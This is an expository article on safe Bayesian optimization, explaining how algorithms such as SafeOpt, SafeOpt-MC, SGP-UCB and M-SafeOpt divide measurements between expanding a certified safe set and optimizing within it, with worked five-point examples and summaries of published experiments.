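# Choosing the next safe point: how safe Bayesian optimization divides its measurements between expanding the safe set and optimizing

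## The decision at each step: enlarge the safe set or search inside it

Safe Bayesian optimization methods look for the best setting of a system when every trial is expensive and a bad trial can do damage. Like ordinary Bayesian optimization, they fit a statistical model to the trials so far and use it to choose the next one, but they only try settings that are safe with high probability according to the model. The search therefore begins at one or a few settings known to be safe. Each later trial can show that more settings are safe or improve the estimate of which safe setting is best. The formula that picks the next trial, called the acquisition rule, determines how the trials are divided between these two uses. SafeOpt, StageOpt, information-theoretic safe exploration, goal-oriented safe exploration and the rules aimed at possible optima differ mainly in this formula.

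Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune the position controller of a small quadrotor. The controller had two gains, which set how strongly it corrected position errors and how much it damped the vehicle's speed. Each trial was a five-second flight with a one-metre change of position, and a pair of gains counted as unsafe if it performed clearly worse than the starting pair. The algorithm chose from a grid of 10,000 pairs, some of them certain to crash the vehicle. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun at (0.1, 0.1), where the model's uncertainty was greatest but the controller is unstable. The safe algorithm began at (−0.4, −0.4), a poor but stable pair, and tried no unsafe gains in 30 flights. Its first few flights stayed close to the starting pair, the next ones were spaced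 coarsely to enlarge the safe region, and the last ones refined the best pair.

Similar problems arise in medicine. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) chose stimulation patterns for an electrode array in a tetraplegic patient, running 564 trials over ten weeks. A bad pattern can cause pain or set back rehabilitation.

On the quadrotor, one function measured both performance and safety. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two, because a controller with high gains can track its path closely and still overshoot and break a limit on its inputs. The algorithm tries to maximize an unknown objective f, while an unknown safety function s must stay at or above a known threshold at every measured point. From here on, that threshold is subtracted from s, so a point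 is safe if s is at least 0 there. If there are several safety functions, a point must satisfy this condition for all of them.

### From measurements to confidence intervals

The usual model for f and s is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x'. The covariance is typically high for close points and falls with distance, so a measurement at one point carries information about its neighbours. Suppose the algorithm has taken measurements y with noise variance τ², and the model's mean before any data is zero. The updated model, the posterior, then has at any point x the mean and variance

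μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured points, and K holds the covariances among the measured points themselves.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise is negligible, and a single measurement returns 1.0. At a nearby point with correlation 0.95, the mean is 0.95 and σ is 0.31, while at a farther point with correlation 0.8, the mean is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the measurements are taken, not on their values. An algorithm can therefore calculate in advance how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty at any point, but not which way it would move the mean.

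The confidence interval at x runs from the lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) to the upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), and its width is u(x) − l(x). (Some papers write √β where this formula has β.) With β = 2, the nearby point above has the interval [0.33, 1.57] and the further one [−0.4, 2.0]. If the function is s, only the nearby point counts as safe, because its lower bound is above 0 and the further point's is not, even though the mean μ(x) is well above 0 at both.

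β is where the safety guarantee comes from. For a single Gaussian value, two standard deviations either side cover about 95 percent of the probability, but an algorithm that makes dozens of decisions over thousands of points needs all the intervals to hold at once. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a value that achieves this:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

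δ is the failure probability that the user accepts for the whole run, and R bounds the size of the noise. γ is the most information that a given number of measurements could provide about the function. It grows during the run, so β grows too. B bounds the function's norm in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). This norm roughly measures how large and how irregular the function is relative to the kernel.

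In practice, most implementations skip the formula and fix β at 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure per step, not over the whole run. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on one randomly generated function, from random safe starts, and 2,862 of the runs measured an unsafe point. None did when β came from a valid formula with δ = 0.01. Their functions had norm 10, so the B term alone puts a valid β above 10. Since they tested only one function here, the 29 percent failure rate doesn't estimate how often β = 2 fails elsewhere, but it does show that β = 2 doesn't guarantee safety.

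The valid formula also has a weakness, its dependence on B. When Fiedler and colleagues set B to 2.5, which was too small for their function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. If B is too large, the intervals become so wide that no new point can qualify as safe, and exploration stops. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a usable B from what an engineer typically knows about a machine.

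### An example with five points

This example has five candidate points in a row, one unit apart, with a safety threshold of 0 and β = 2. After some measurements, the model gives these intervals.

| Point | Safety interval | Width | Objective interval | Width | Certified safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | [−1.3, 1.9] | 3.2 | [−1.0, 0.8] | 1.8 | no |
| x = 1 | [0.1, 1.7] | 1.6 | [0.0, 0.6] | 0.6 | yes |
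| x = 2 | [1.0, 1.4] | 0.4 | [1.0, 1.8] | 0.8 | yes |
| x = 3 | [0.2, 1.4] | 1.2 | [0.9, 2.3] | 1.4 | yes |
| x = 4 | [−1.3, 1.9] | 3.2 | [0.5, 3.5] | 3.0 | no |

The certified safe set, the points that the data so far show to be safe with high probability, is {1, 2, 3}, and the algorithm may measure only these points. Both x = 0 and x = 4 have a mean safety value of 0.3, so the model predicts that they are safe too, but their lower bounds are far below the threshold.

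The certified set depends heavily on β. With the same data but β = 3, every interval would be 1.5 times as wide. The lower safety bounds at x = 1 and x = 3 would drop to −0.3 and −0.1, so only x = 2 would remain certified.

### Two ways to certify a point

In the original SafeOpt, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, certified new points with a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the safety function can change with distance. If s changes by at most L per unit, then at distance d(x, x') from x it cannot lie below l(x) − L·d(x, x'), provided the lower bound at x is right. The Lipschitz test therefore certifies x' when some point x in the certified set satisfies

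l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ 0.

The posterior-only test uses no Lipschitz constant. It certifies x' when the model's own lower bound there is high enough:

l(x') ≥ 0.

If L = 1 in the example and the Lipschitz test starts from x = 2, where the lower bound is 1.0, it gives 1.0 − 1 = 0 at x = 1 and x = 3, so both exactly meet the threshold of 0 and pass. The test then gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 at x = 4 from x = 3, and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 at x = 0 from x = 1, so x = 4 and x = 0 fail. The posterior-only test certifies the same three points, x = 1, 2 and 3, because their lower bounds are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2.

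This agreement depends on the value of L, though. With L = 1.1, the Lipschitz test starting from x = 2 would certify no new points. With L = 0.5, it would certify all five points, including the two where the model's lower bound is −1.3. If the true slope is steeper than 0.5, the algorithm could then measure an unsafe point.

This sensitivity is the main argument for dropping L. Berkenkamp and colleagues found it hard to specify a suitable constant, and noted that the kernel already encodes how smooth the function is. They used the posterior-only test on the quadrotor. The test keeps the safety guarantee as long as β is valid, but they found it difficult to prove that the algorithm will then explore everything it safely could. Bottero and colleagues later proved this for their own acquisition rule. As a compromise, Sui and colleagues had also allowed a point to pass by either test. The algorithm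 then expands the safe set more aggressively and depends less on L, but the bound on the number of measurements it needs is weaker.

Fiedler and colleagues argue the other way. Practitioners can interpret a limit L on the function's slope and often know one, while hardly anyone can state the function's norm in the kernel's space. They therefore certify x' as safe when y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ 0, where y is the raw measurement at x and E is a known bound on the noise. This test doesn't use a confidence interval, so a bad β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. They have no proof that the algorithm explores fully, and they suspect that there are odd cases where it does not. I attribute the disagreement to what a user actually knows about the system.

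 SafeOpt's original test asks the most of that knowledge, because it needs a correct L and also a correct β, from which l(x) comes.

### What the safe seed can lead to

Before any data is collected, no point can pass either test, because the model's mean is zero everywhere and every lower bound is negative. The user therefore has to supply a safe seed, one or more points known to be safe, usually from a simulation or from experience. The seed also has to exceed the safety threshold by some margin. On the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the threshold at the starting controller's performance, because then no neighbouring gains could have passed.

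The seed limits how far any safe algorithm can get. Suppose an algorithm could learn s to within an error ε at every point it is allowed to measure. From a set S of such points it could then certify every x' for which some x in S satisfies

s(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ 0.

The reachable safe set is the result of adding those points to S, measuring them too, and repeating until no new points pass. The formula uses the true s instead of the model's lower bound, so the set describes what could be reached with enough measurements and does not depend on the acquisition rule. For the posterior-only test, Bottero and colleagues build the set without L. In each round, they add the points that every model with valid intervals would certify once its uncertainty on the current set has fallen to ε.

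In the example, x = 4 has to be certified from x = 3, because s(2) is at most 1.4 and x = 4 is two units away from x = 2. If the true value of s(3) is 1.2 and ε is 0.1, then 1.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, and x = 4 is reachable. If s(3) is 0.9, the result is −0.2, and no number of measurements will certify x = 4 by the Lipschitz test, even if it is safe.

This is why the target is the best point in the reachable safe set and not the best point overall. The global best may be unsafe. It may also be safe but separated from the seed by a stretch of unsafe points, which an algorithm that measures only certified points cannot cross. Sui and colleagues mention this second case in the 2018 paper.

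### Which expansion is worth a measurement

Reaching a new point helps the optimization only if that point might be the best. Among the certified points, x = 2 has the highest lower bound on the objective, 1.0, so the algorithm is already assured of at least that value. The objective at x = 4 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, so x = 4 might be the best point. Its upper bound is also well above the highest upper bound in the certified set, 2.3. The point x = 0 cannot be the best, because its upper bound of 0.8 is below the 1.0 assured at x = 2.

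The two ends have the same safety interval, so a rule based on safety alone would rank them equally. A measurement that raised the lower safety bound to 1.0 would certify x = 4 if taken at x = 3, or x = 0 if taken at x = 1. Only the measurement at x = 3 could lead to a better optimum. It would also improve the estimate of the objective at x = 3, which is still a candidate for the optimum, while x = 1 is ruled out because its upper bound on the objective is 0.6.

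### Two measures of regret

Whether a measurement at x = 1 counts as a waste, and how large a one, depends on the yardstick. Write f* for the best value in the reachable safe set. Simple regret after T measurements is the gap between f* and the best point measured so far:

f* − max f(xₜ), over t = 1 to T.

Average regret is the same gap averaged over every point measured:

(1/T) Σ (f* − f(xₜ)).

Suppose the true objective values at x = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, that x = 4 is the best reachable point, and that one measurement at x = 3 is enough to certify x = 4 as safe. An algorithm that measures x = 1, then x = 3, then x = 4 falls short of the best value by 1.7, 0.4 and 0, so its simple regret is 0 and its average regret is 0.7. A more cautious algorithm that measures x = 3 three times falls short by 0.4 each time, so its simple regret and average regret are both 0.4. The cautious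 algorithm has lower average regret even though it never measures the best point.

If both algorithms continue as they are, the explorer's average regret falls below the timid algorithm's at the sixth measurement, when the explorer's average is 0.35 and the timid algorithm's is still 0.4. The detour to x = 1 accounts for 1.7 of the explorer's total gap of 2.1, but it affects simple regret only through the delay of one measurement. Repeatedly measuring a point that is good but not the best is penalized more heavily under simple regret than under average regret, especially in short runs.

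Simple regret suits a controller on a test bench, where only the final gains matter, whereas average regret is a better fit when each trial is a treatment that affects a patient. Sui and colleagues (2015) reported simple regret in their experiments on synthetic functions because they aimed to identify the best point. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) belongs to the bandit tradition, which usually focuses on the reward collected along the way. Because f* covers only reachable points, an algorithm that ignores safety can have negative regret, as the unconstrained one did in the 2015 experiments. Neither measure reflects how much of the reachable set is still uncertified, unless the best point lies there.

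## Rules that only optimize within the certified set

The simplest acquisition rule uses an optimizer designed without safety in mind but lets it choose only among certified points. Every measurement is therefore safe if the confidence intervals hold. The certified set grows only when a measurement chosen to optimize the objective also happens to certify a new point.

One such optimizer is GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which measures the point with the highest upper bound on the objective:

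next x = the certified x that maximizes μ(x) + βσ(x).

The upper bound is high where the mean is high or the uncertainty is large, so the rule measures both promising and little-known points. In the five-point example, the upper bounds at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 1.8 and 2.3, so GP-UCB measures x = 3. The algorithm could also certify x = 4 from this point, but GP-UCB doesn't use that fact when choosing.

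Max-value entropy search (MES) instead measures the point expected to reveal most about the objective's highest value, m. Bottero and colleagues give the mutual information between m and a measurement at x as the average, over the values that m might take, of

θψ(θ) / (2Ψ(θ)) − ln Ψ(θ), with θ = (m − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Here ψ and Ψ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. If the algorithm uses a single sampled value of m, the rule chooses the point with the smallest θ, which is the point whose mean lies the fewest standard deviations below m. With β = 2, σ is a quarter of the interval's width, so for m = 1.8 the values of θ at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 0.57, and MES also measures x = 3.

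### How the search stalls

Suppose the objective interval at x = 3 in the example is [0.2, 0.9] instead, and everything else stays the same. The point x = 4 still has the highest upper bound, 3.5, and the way to certify it is still to measure x = 3. But among the certified points, x = 2 now has the highest upper bound, 1.8, so GP-UCB measures there. More measurements at x = 2 narrow its interval around the true value, which is at least 1.0 if the original interval is right. The upper bound at x = 2 therefore never drops to 0.9, and with β fixed, GP-UCB never measures x = 3.

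Measuring x = 2 repeatedly doesn't help certify x = 4 either, because with L = 1 the Lipschitz test can't certify a point that far from x = 2. The measurements give some information about x = 3 through the kernel, but not much, because the safety interval at x = 2 is already only 0.4 wide.

MES has the same problem. For m = 1.8, θ at x = 3 is now 7.1, so the expected information there is about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.08 at x = 2.

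Suppose the true objective values at x = 2, 3 and 4 are 1.4, 0.6 and 2.0, and x = 4 is reachable. An algorithm stalled at x = 2 falls 0.6 short of the value at x = 4 at every measurement. If it had instead measured x = 3 once, certified x = 4 and then measured there, its total objective value would have been higher by the third measurement.

Sui and colleagues had already described this problem in 2015 for a safe version of GP-UCB. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, ran such a rule as a baseline on 100 random points in a disc, with separate objective and safety functions. Its total regret, averaged across 30 random problems, grew almost linearly over 500 measurements, like that of an algorithm with a regret of 0.6 on every measurement. They attribute this to its failure to expand the safe set properly.

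### Why it matters how the two functions are related

Bottero and colleagues tested MES restricted to certified points on 50 functions drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian process, with 100 iterations on each. When one function served as both objective and safety function, restricted MES did about as well as SafeOpt and as their own method, which has an explicit expansion term. When they drew the objective and safety functions independently, restricted MES did very poorly, while the other methods did much as before. Its rate of safety violations was still similar to those of the other methods restricted to certified points, since they all defined the certified set in the same way.

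The difference comes from what a measurement at the edge of the certified set can achieve. Suppose f and s are the same function, so that the safety intervals in the example are also the objective intervals. The upper bounds at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1.7, 1.4 and 1.4, so GP-UCB measures x = 1, at the edge. It typically picks an edge point, because these points tend to be far from earlier measurements and so have wide intervals. A high result at x = 1 would make it a better candidate for the optimum and would also help to certify x = 0. A low result would rule it out as the optimum, but would also mean that s(1) is too low for x = 1 to have certified much.

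When the objective and safety functions are independent, a low objective value at an edge point gives no information about the safety value there. In the altered example, f(3) is at most 0.9, yet s(3) could be as high as 1.4, which would be enough to certify x = 4. The optimizer drops x = 3 because of its objective value, so the safe set does not expand through that point.

Using the same function as both objective and safety function doesn't guarantee success, though. Bottero and colleagues also built a one-dimensional example of this kind, with a safe seed at 0 and a modest peak at −2.5. The best safe point lay to the right, beyond a stretch where the function came very close to the threshold. An algorithm had to measure this stretch very accurately to get past it, even though the values there were among the worst in the safe region. Restricted MES mostly measured around the peak at −2.5.

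In four and six dimensions, Bottero and colleagues tested the methods on a function with a low peak at the seed and higher peaks further out, again with f and s identical. Restricted MES did worst. The noise differed between the two halves of the domain, which also hurt the performance of the SafeOpt-type methods, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Restricted MES's good result on random functions seems to depend on the shape of those functions. Bottero and colleagues attribute that result to the edge of the safe set being, more often than not, a promising place for the optimum.

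### The case for leaving expansion out

The main advantage of these rules is that they are easy to compute. SafeOpt-type algorithms compute two subsets of the certified set: expanders, which could certify a new point if measured, and maximizers, which could still be the best point. This requires a finite list of candidates, usually a grid, and grids become impractical beyond about three dimensions.

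Fiedler and colleagues therefore dropped both subsets in their algorithm LoS-GP-UCB (Lipschitz-only safe GP-UCB). It uses their noise-bound test, in which each measurement y certifies a ball of radius (y − E)/L around the measured point, where E is the bound on the noise. If y = 0.5, E = 0.02 and L = 2, the radius is 0.24. The certified set is the union of these balls. The algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper bound, using a gradient method from several starting points, and measures the best point it finds in any of them. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and standard Bayesian optimization software can run them without a grid.

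They also considered measuring the point with the largest posterior variance, which would be closer to SafeOpt. They report that the upper bound did slightly better in their experiments, but give no figures.

LoS-GP-UCB was compared with two versions of SafeOpt on 100 random one-dimensional functions, with 1,000 runs on each. One version used a theoretically valid β, and the other, called LoSBO, used the noise-bound test. LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than the version with a valid β. The comparison with LoSBO is more informative because both algorithms use β = 2 and the same certification test and differ mainly in how they pick the next point. LoSBO measures the point with the widest interval among the expanders and maximizers, while LoS-GP-UCB measures the certified point with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule seems to perform slightly worse on such problems,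 but the two rules differ in both the candidates they consider and the quantity they maximize, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from dropping expanders and maximizers. LoS-GP-UCB's advantage over the version with a valid β could come entirely from its smaller β.

Fiedler and colleagues concluded that stalling was not a severe problem here, and they suspect this is because they set β = 2. That setting gives narrower confidence intervals than a valid β would, which they describe as overoptimism leading to fairly aggressive exploration. This doesn't affect safety under the noise-bound test. Stalling may also have been less of a problem because the objective was its own safety function in all their experiments, which is the favourable case for a rule without an expansion step.

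They then ran LoS-GP-UCB on three standard test functions, with 100 runs of 100 iterations on each: Camelback in two dimensions, Hartmann in six and a Gaussian bump in ten. They plotted the results without stating numbers. The only competitor was random search, so the runs can't show whether an expansion step would have helped. The ten-dimensional function, exp(−4‖x‖²), is an easy case for this question. It has a single peak, and the search began where its value was 0.4, at a distance of about 0.48 from the peak. Every step uphill leads towards the optimum and gives a larger certified ball.

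### Random safe measurements first

SGP-UCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, deals with stalling by postponing the optimization. For the first T₀ measurements it picks points at random from the safe seed, ignoring the objective. After that it follows GP-UCB over all the points that pass the posterior-only test. (StageOpt also expands first and optimizes afterwards, but it chooses its first-phase measurements deliberately.)

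The random phase has to certify the optimum before GP-UCB takes over. Amani and colleagues define the optimum x* as the best point whose safety value is at least ε, whether or not a chain of safe measurements could reach it from the seed. If the intervals are valid, the lower safety bound at x* can't be more than one full width below the true value:

l(x*) ≥ s(x*) − 2βσ(x*) ≥ ε − 2βσ(x*).

So x* is certified once its safety interval, which has width 2βσ(x*), is no wider than ε. The algorithm doesn't know where x* is, so the random measurements have to reduce the uncertainty that much everywhere x* might be.

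This is possible if the safety function is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features, as with a linear or polynomial kernel. If the seed points differ enough in their features, measuring them determines the weights, and the weights determine s everywhere. For large enough samples, the required length is about

T₀ = 8τ²β² / (λε²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ measures how well the seed covers the feature direction it covers worst. With τ = 0.1, β = 3, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 720 measurements, and halving ε makes it four times as many.

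Amani and colleagues prove that the total regret is then at most a constant times T₀, plus the usual GP-UCB term. For common smooth kernels, both terms grow more slowly than the number of measurements, so the average regret tends to zero.

The drawback is that the seed must contain enough independent points: about d for a linear safety function in d dimensions, and six for a quadratic one in two dimensions. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, the sufficient number grows roughly like (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ, where T is the total number of measurements. In the altered five-point example, a seed of x = 1, 2 and 3 would help because ten random measurements would miss x = 3 with a probability of only about 2 percent. If the seed is x = 2 alone, the random phase only measures x = 2, and GP-UCB then stalls there as before.

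The experiments show the same dependence on the seed. With a small seed, SGP-UCB did poorly. With a medium one, StageOpt did well against SGP-UCB on average, and with a large one, SGP-UCB beat both StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt. That last result doesn't isolate the effect of the acquisition rule, because the other two methods certified points with a Lipschitz constant while SGP-UCB used the posterior-only test, and the optimum lay outside the set that the other two could reach. Amani and colleagues ended the first phase when the safe region had stopped growing for at least 20 iterations, or after at most 100 iterations, rather than using the theoretical T₀.

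### When safety is monotone

In some problems, searching for a better value is enough to reach the edge of the certified set. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) gives the example of finding the highest tolerable dose of a drug. The unknown function f depends on the dose v, between 0 and 1, and on the patient's characteristics x. It increases with v, and the aim is to make it as large as possible without exceeding a safety limit h. A dose is therefore certified when the upper bound on f at that dose is at most h.

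The certified doses with the highest upper bound are then the doses at the edge, where the bound equals h. M-SafeUCB finds the largest such dose for each x and measures the one with the greatest uncertainty. If the result lowers the upper bound there, the edge moves to a higher dose. The algorithm needs no list of expanders. If a dose is safe, so is every lower dose for the same patient, and the zero dose is assumed to be safe for everyone. If f is continuous, no unsafe region separates a safe dose from the starting point.

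The argument relies on the objective increasing with the dose as well. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, drop this condition because a drug's benefit may peak at an intermediate dose while its toxicity keeps rising. They assume that a zero dose is safe for every x, and that each unit of dose raises the toxicity g by at least a known amount G and the objective by at most a known amount F.

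Plain GP-UCB can still miss the optimum under these assumptions. If the objective has a small peak at a low dose, then a dip, then a higher peak at a dose not yet certified, the rule stays at the small peak, just as it stayed at x = 2. The 2024 algorithm, M-SafeOpt, therefore keeps an expansion step, but it can calculate when expansion is pointless. Suppose that G = 2 and that the lower bound on toxicity at the highest certified dose is 0.4 below the limit. The safe range can then extend by at most 0.2. If F = 3 and the upper bound on the objective at that dose is 1.2, the objective within the extension can't exceed 1.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. If another certified point already has a lower bound of 1.9 on the objective, the algorithm doesn't expand here. If the best lower bound is 1.5, it may still expand.

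In a simulated trial of two drugs, M-SafeOpt gave no unsafe doses and its average regret fell steadily, while a version of SafeOpt kept measuring poor doses near the edge. When the objective also rises with the dose, the optimum is at the edge, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate search inside the certified range. Losalka and Scarlett prove that the average regret tends to zero for common smooth kernels. Their bound contains the factor 1 + F/G, so it is weak when toxicity barely rises with the dose but the benefit may rise quickly.

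## SafeOpt: the widest interval among expanders and maximizers

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, measures whichever maximizer or expander has the widest confidence interval. A point can therefore qualify for measurement solely because it could expand the safe set.

### One iteration

Sui and colleagues used a single function as both objective and safety function. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to separate functions and called it SafeOpt-MC (for multiple constraints). The steps below follow their version, with l_f(x) and u_f(x) as the bounds on the objective and l_s(x) and u_s(x) as the bounds on the safety function.

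SafeOpt first updates the Gaussian process with the latest measurement and computes new intervals. It then intersects each new interval with the old one at the same point, so intervals never widen. For example, if the safety interval at x = 3 was [0.2, 1.4] and the new one is [0.3, 1.5], SafeOpt keeps [0.3, 1.4]. At the seed points, the lower safety bound starts at the threshold, so these points stay certified.

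The algorithm then runs the Lipschitz test from every certified point and adds the points that pass. No point leaves the certified set, because the lower bounds never fall. In the five-point example, the certified set is {1, 2, 3}.

The maximizers, M, are the certified points x with

u_f(x) ≥ max l_f(x'), over all certified x'.

The highest lower bound on the objective is 1.0, at x = 2. The upper bounds at x = 2 and x = 3 are 1.8 and 2.3, so both points are maximizers. The upper bound at x = 1 is only 0.6, so M = {2, 3}.

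The expanders, G, are the certified points x for which some uncertified point x' satisfies

u_s(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ 0.

This is the Lipschitz test with the upper bound in place of the lower one. It checks whether x' would pass if the safety value at x were as high as its interval allows. With L = 1, testing x' = 0 from x = 1 gives 1.7 − 1 = 0.7, and testing x' = 4 from x = 3 gives 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. Both uncertified points are two units from x = 2, and testing either one from there gives 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. So G = {1, 3}.

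Each point now has two widths, one for each function, and SafeOpt-MC uses the larger one.

| Point | Member of | Safety width | Objective width | Larger width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | G | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| x = 2 | M | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x = 3 | M and G | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

SafeOpt therefore measures x = 1. This is a poor choice, because the measurement can only help certify x = 0, where the objective is at most 0.8.

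The user can stop the search once the largest width in M ∪ G falls to a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt then returns the certified point with the highest lower bound on the objective. If the user stopped now, SafeOpt would return x = 2, even though the mean is higher at x = 3 (1.6 against 1.4).

### Why one width can serve both aims

With a single function, each point has only one interval, which determines both whether the point could be the best and whether it could certify a neighbour. When SafeOpt measures a maximizer, a high result raises the lower bound and may rule out other candidates, while a low result reduces the upper bound and may remove the point from M. At an expander, a high result may certify a new point, and a low one may show that the expander cannot certify anything. A wide interval leaves room for a large change in either direction, so the rule needs no extra parameter to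 weigh expansion against optimization.

One measurement can also serve both aims. Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional run in which SafeOpt had found a local maximum after five measurements. As it expanded the safe set, it found higher values, which ruled out all the earlier maximizers. After 13 measurements, it had found the global maximum.

A simpler rule would measure the most uncertain certified point, whether or not it belongs to M or G. Berkenkamp and colleagues reject this rule because it uses measurements to learn the whole function. SafeOpt can skip a point in the interior of the certified set if its objective is clearly too low and no uncertified point is within its reach. In the five-point example, every certified point belongs to M or G, so the two rules make the same choice.

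### Why the first measurements fall on the border

The certified set starts as a small region around the seed, and its widest intervals are at the border, farthest from the data.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise is negligible, β = 2 and the seed returns 1.0. At a point whose correlation with the seed is ρ, the mean is ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The posterior-only test certifies this point if ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0, so ρ must be at least 0.89. The interval's width is 0 at the seed and grows to 1.79 at the border, so the next measurement goes to the border. If the result there is good, the border moves outwards and the following measurement goes to the new border.

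Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the algorithm's early behaviour as almost pure exploration. This changes when the measured safety values come close to the threshold. The upper bounds at the border of the safe set are then too low to certify anything further out, so the border points stop being expanders. From then on, the algorithm switches between maximizers and the remaining expanders.

### How shrinking widths lead to convergence

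Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, M and G can only shrink, because the upper bounds fall and the best lower bound on the objective rises. SafeOpt always measures the most uncertain point in M ∪ G, meaning the one with the widest interval.

Measuring a point with a wide interval yields a lot of information about the function, and the total information from n measurements can't exceed γ. SafeOpt therefore can't keep finding wide intervals. After n measurements in a stage, the largest width w in M ∪ G satisfies

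w ≤ √(Cβ²γ/n), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. If β²γ grows more slowly than n, the width eventually falls to ε.

Suppose the widest interval among expanders and maximizers has shrunk to at most ε, but part of the reachable safe set is still uncertified. By the definition of the reachable safe set, some certified point x and uncertified point x' satisfy s(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ 0. The upper bound at x is at least s(x), so x is an expander and its interval has width at most ε. Its lower bound is then at least s(x) − ε, which is high enough for x' to pass the Lipschitz test. So the certified set grows and a new stage begins.

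Each new stage adds at least one point, so the number of stages is finite. In the last stage, the best reachable point is a maximizer with an interval no wider than ε. Its lower bound is therefore within ε of its true value, and the point that SafeOpt returns has a lower bound at least as high. The returned point's value is therefore within ε of the best reachable value.

If N is the number of points that would be reachable with perfect measurements, this argument guarantees success once

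n / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε².

The guarantee proves that the search finishes, but its bound on the number of measurements is very loose. With τ = 0.1, β = 3, ε = 0.1, five reachable points and γ fixed at 20, the bound is about 187,000, although 36 measurements at each point, 180 in all, would be enough to narrow every interval to 0.1. The bound is so high partly because it assumes that each stage adds only one point and that the widths have to shrink all over again each time.

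### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid, drawn from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm used as its model. They ran each safe algorithm for 100 iterations from each of 100 random safe seeds per function, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. They estimated L from the slopes of several other random functions.

On average, SafeOpt had lower simple regret than GP-UCB restricted to points certified as safe, which sometimes stalled at a local optimum. The paper shows the regret as curves and gives no figures for the gap. Both algorithms very rarely measured an unsafe point, whereas unrestricted GP-UCB measured a number of them.

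The second test used movie ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which covers 943 users and 1,682 movies. The algorithms recommended movies to one user at a time and had to avoid any that the user would rate below the overall average. They could only recommend movies that the user had rated, so the true rating was available as feedback. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and all scored above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from unrestricted GP-UCB, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

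In the third test, the algorithms chose electrode settings for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats. The aim was to maximize leg muscle activity, and a weak response counted as unsafe. The model came from 351 recorded stimulations with 126 settings.

The evidence for SafeOpt's selection rule is weaker in these two applications than on the random functions. SafeOpt reached only a slightly larger set of movies than restricted GP-UCB, and all the algorithms brought the regret to zero within fairly few iterations. In the spinal-cord test, the average muscle response was nearly the same for both safe algorithms. The two applications show clearly that restricting the search to certified points prevents most unsafe measurements, but they don't show much benefit from the expanders. All three tests used one function as both the objective and the safety constraint, so SafeOpt never had to compare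 interval widths measured in different units.

### Several functions and the choice of units

With q safety functions, SafeOpt-MC measures the objective and all q safety functions in every trial. A point can pass the safety test for different functions from different neighbours, so a point counts as an expander if its upper bound on just one safety function is high enough to reach an uncertified point. SafeOpt-MC then picks the point in M ∪ G with the widest confidence interval for any function, including the objective. The convergence argument still works, but γ has to cover q + 1 measurements per trial, which raises the bound on the number of trials needed to converge.

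The rule compares widths directly, even if one function is a distance and another is a speed. Suppose the user converts the safety function in the five-point example from centimetres of clearance to decimetres. Every safety value is divided by ten, and L drops from 1 to 0.1. The certified set, M and G all stay the same, because both sides of each test shrink by the same factor. But the safety widths at x = 1, 2 and 3 are now 0.16, 0.04 and 0.12, while the objective widths are still 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4. The objective width is now the larger one at all three points, so SafeOpt measures x = 3 instead of x = 1.

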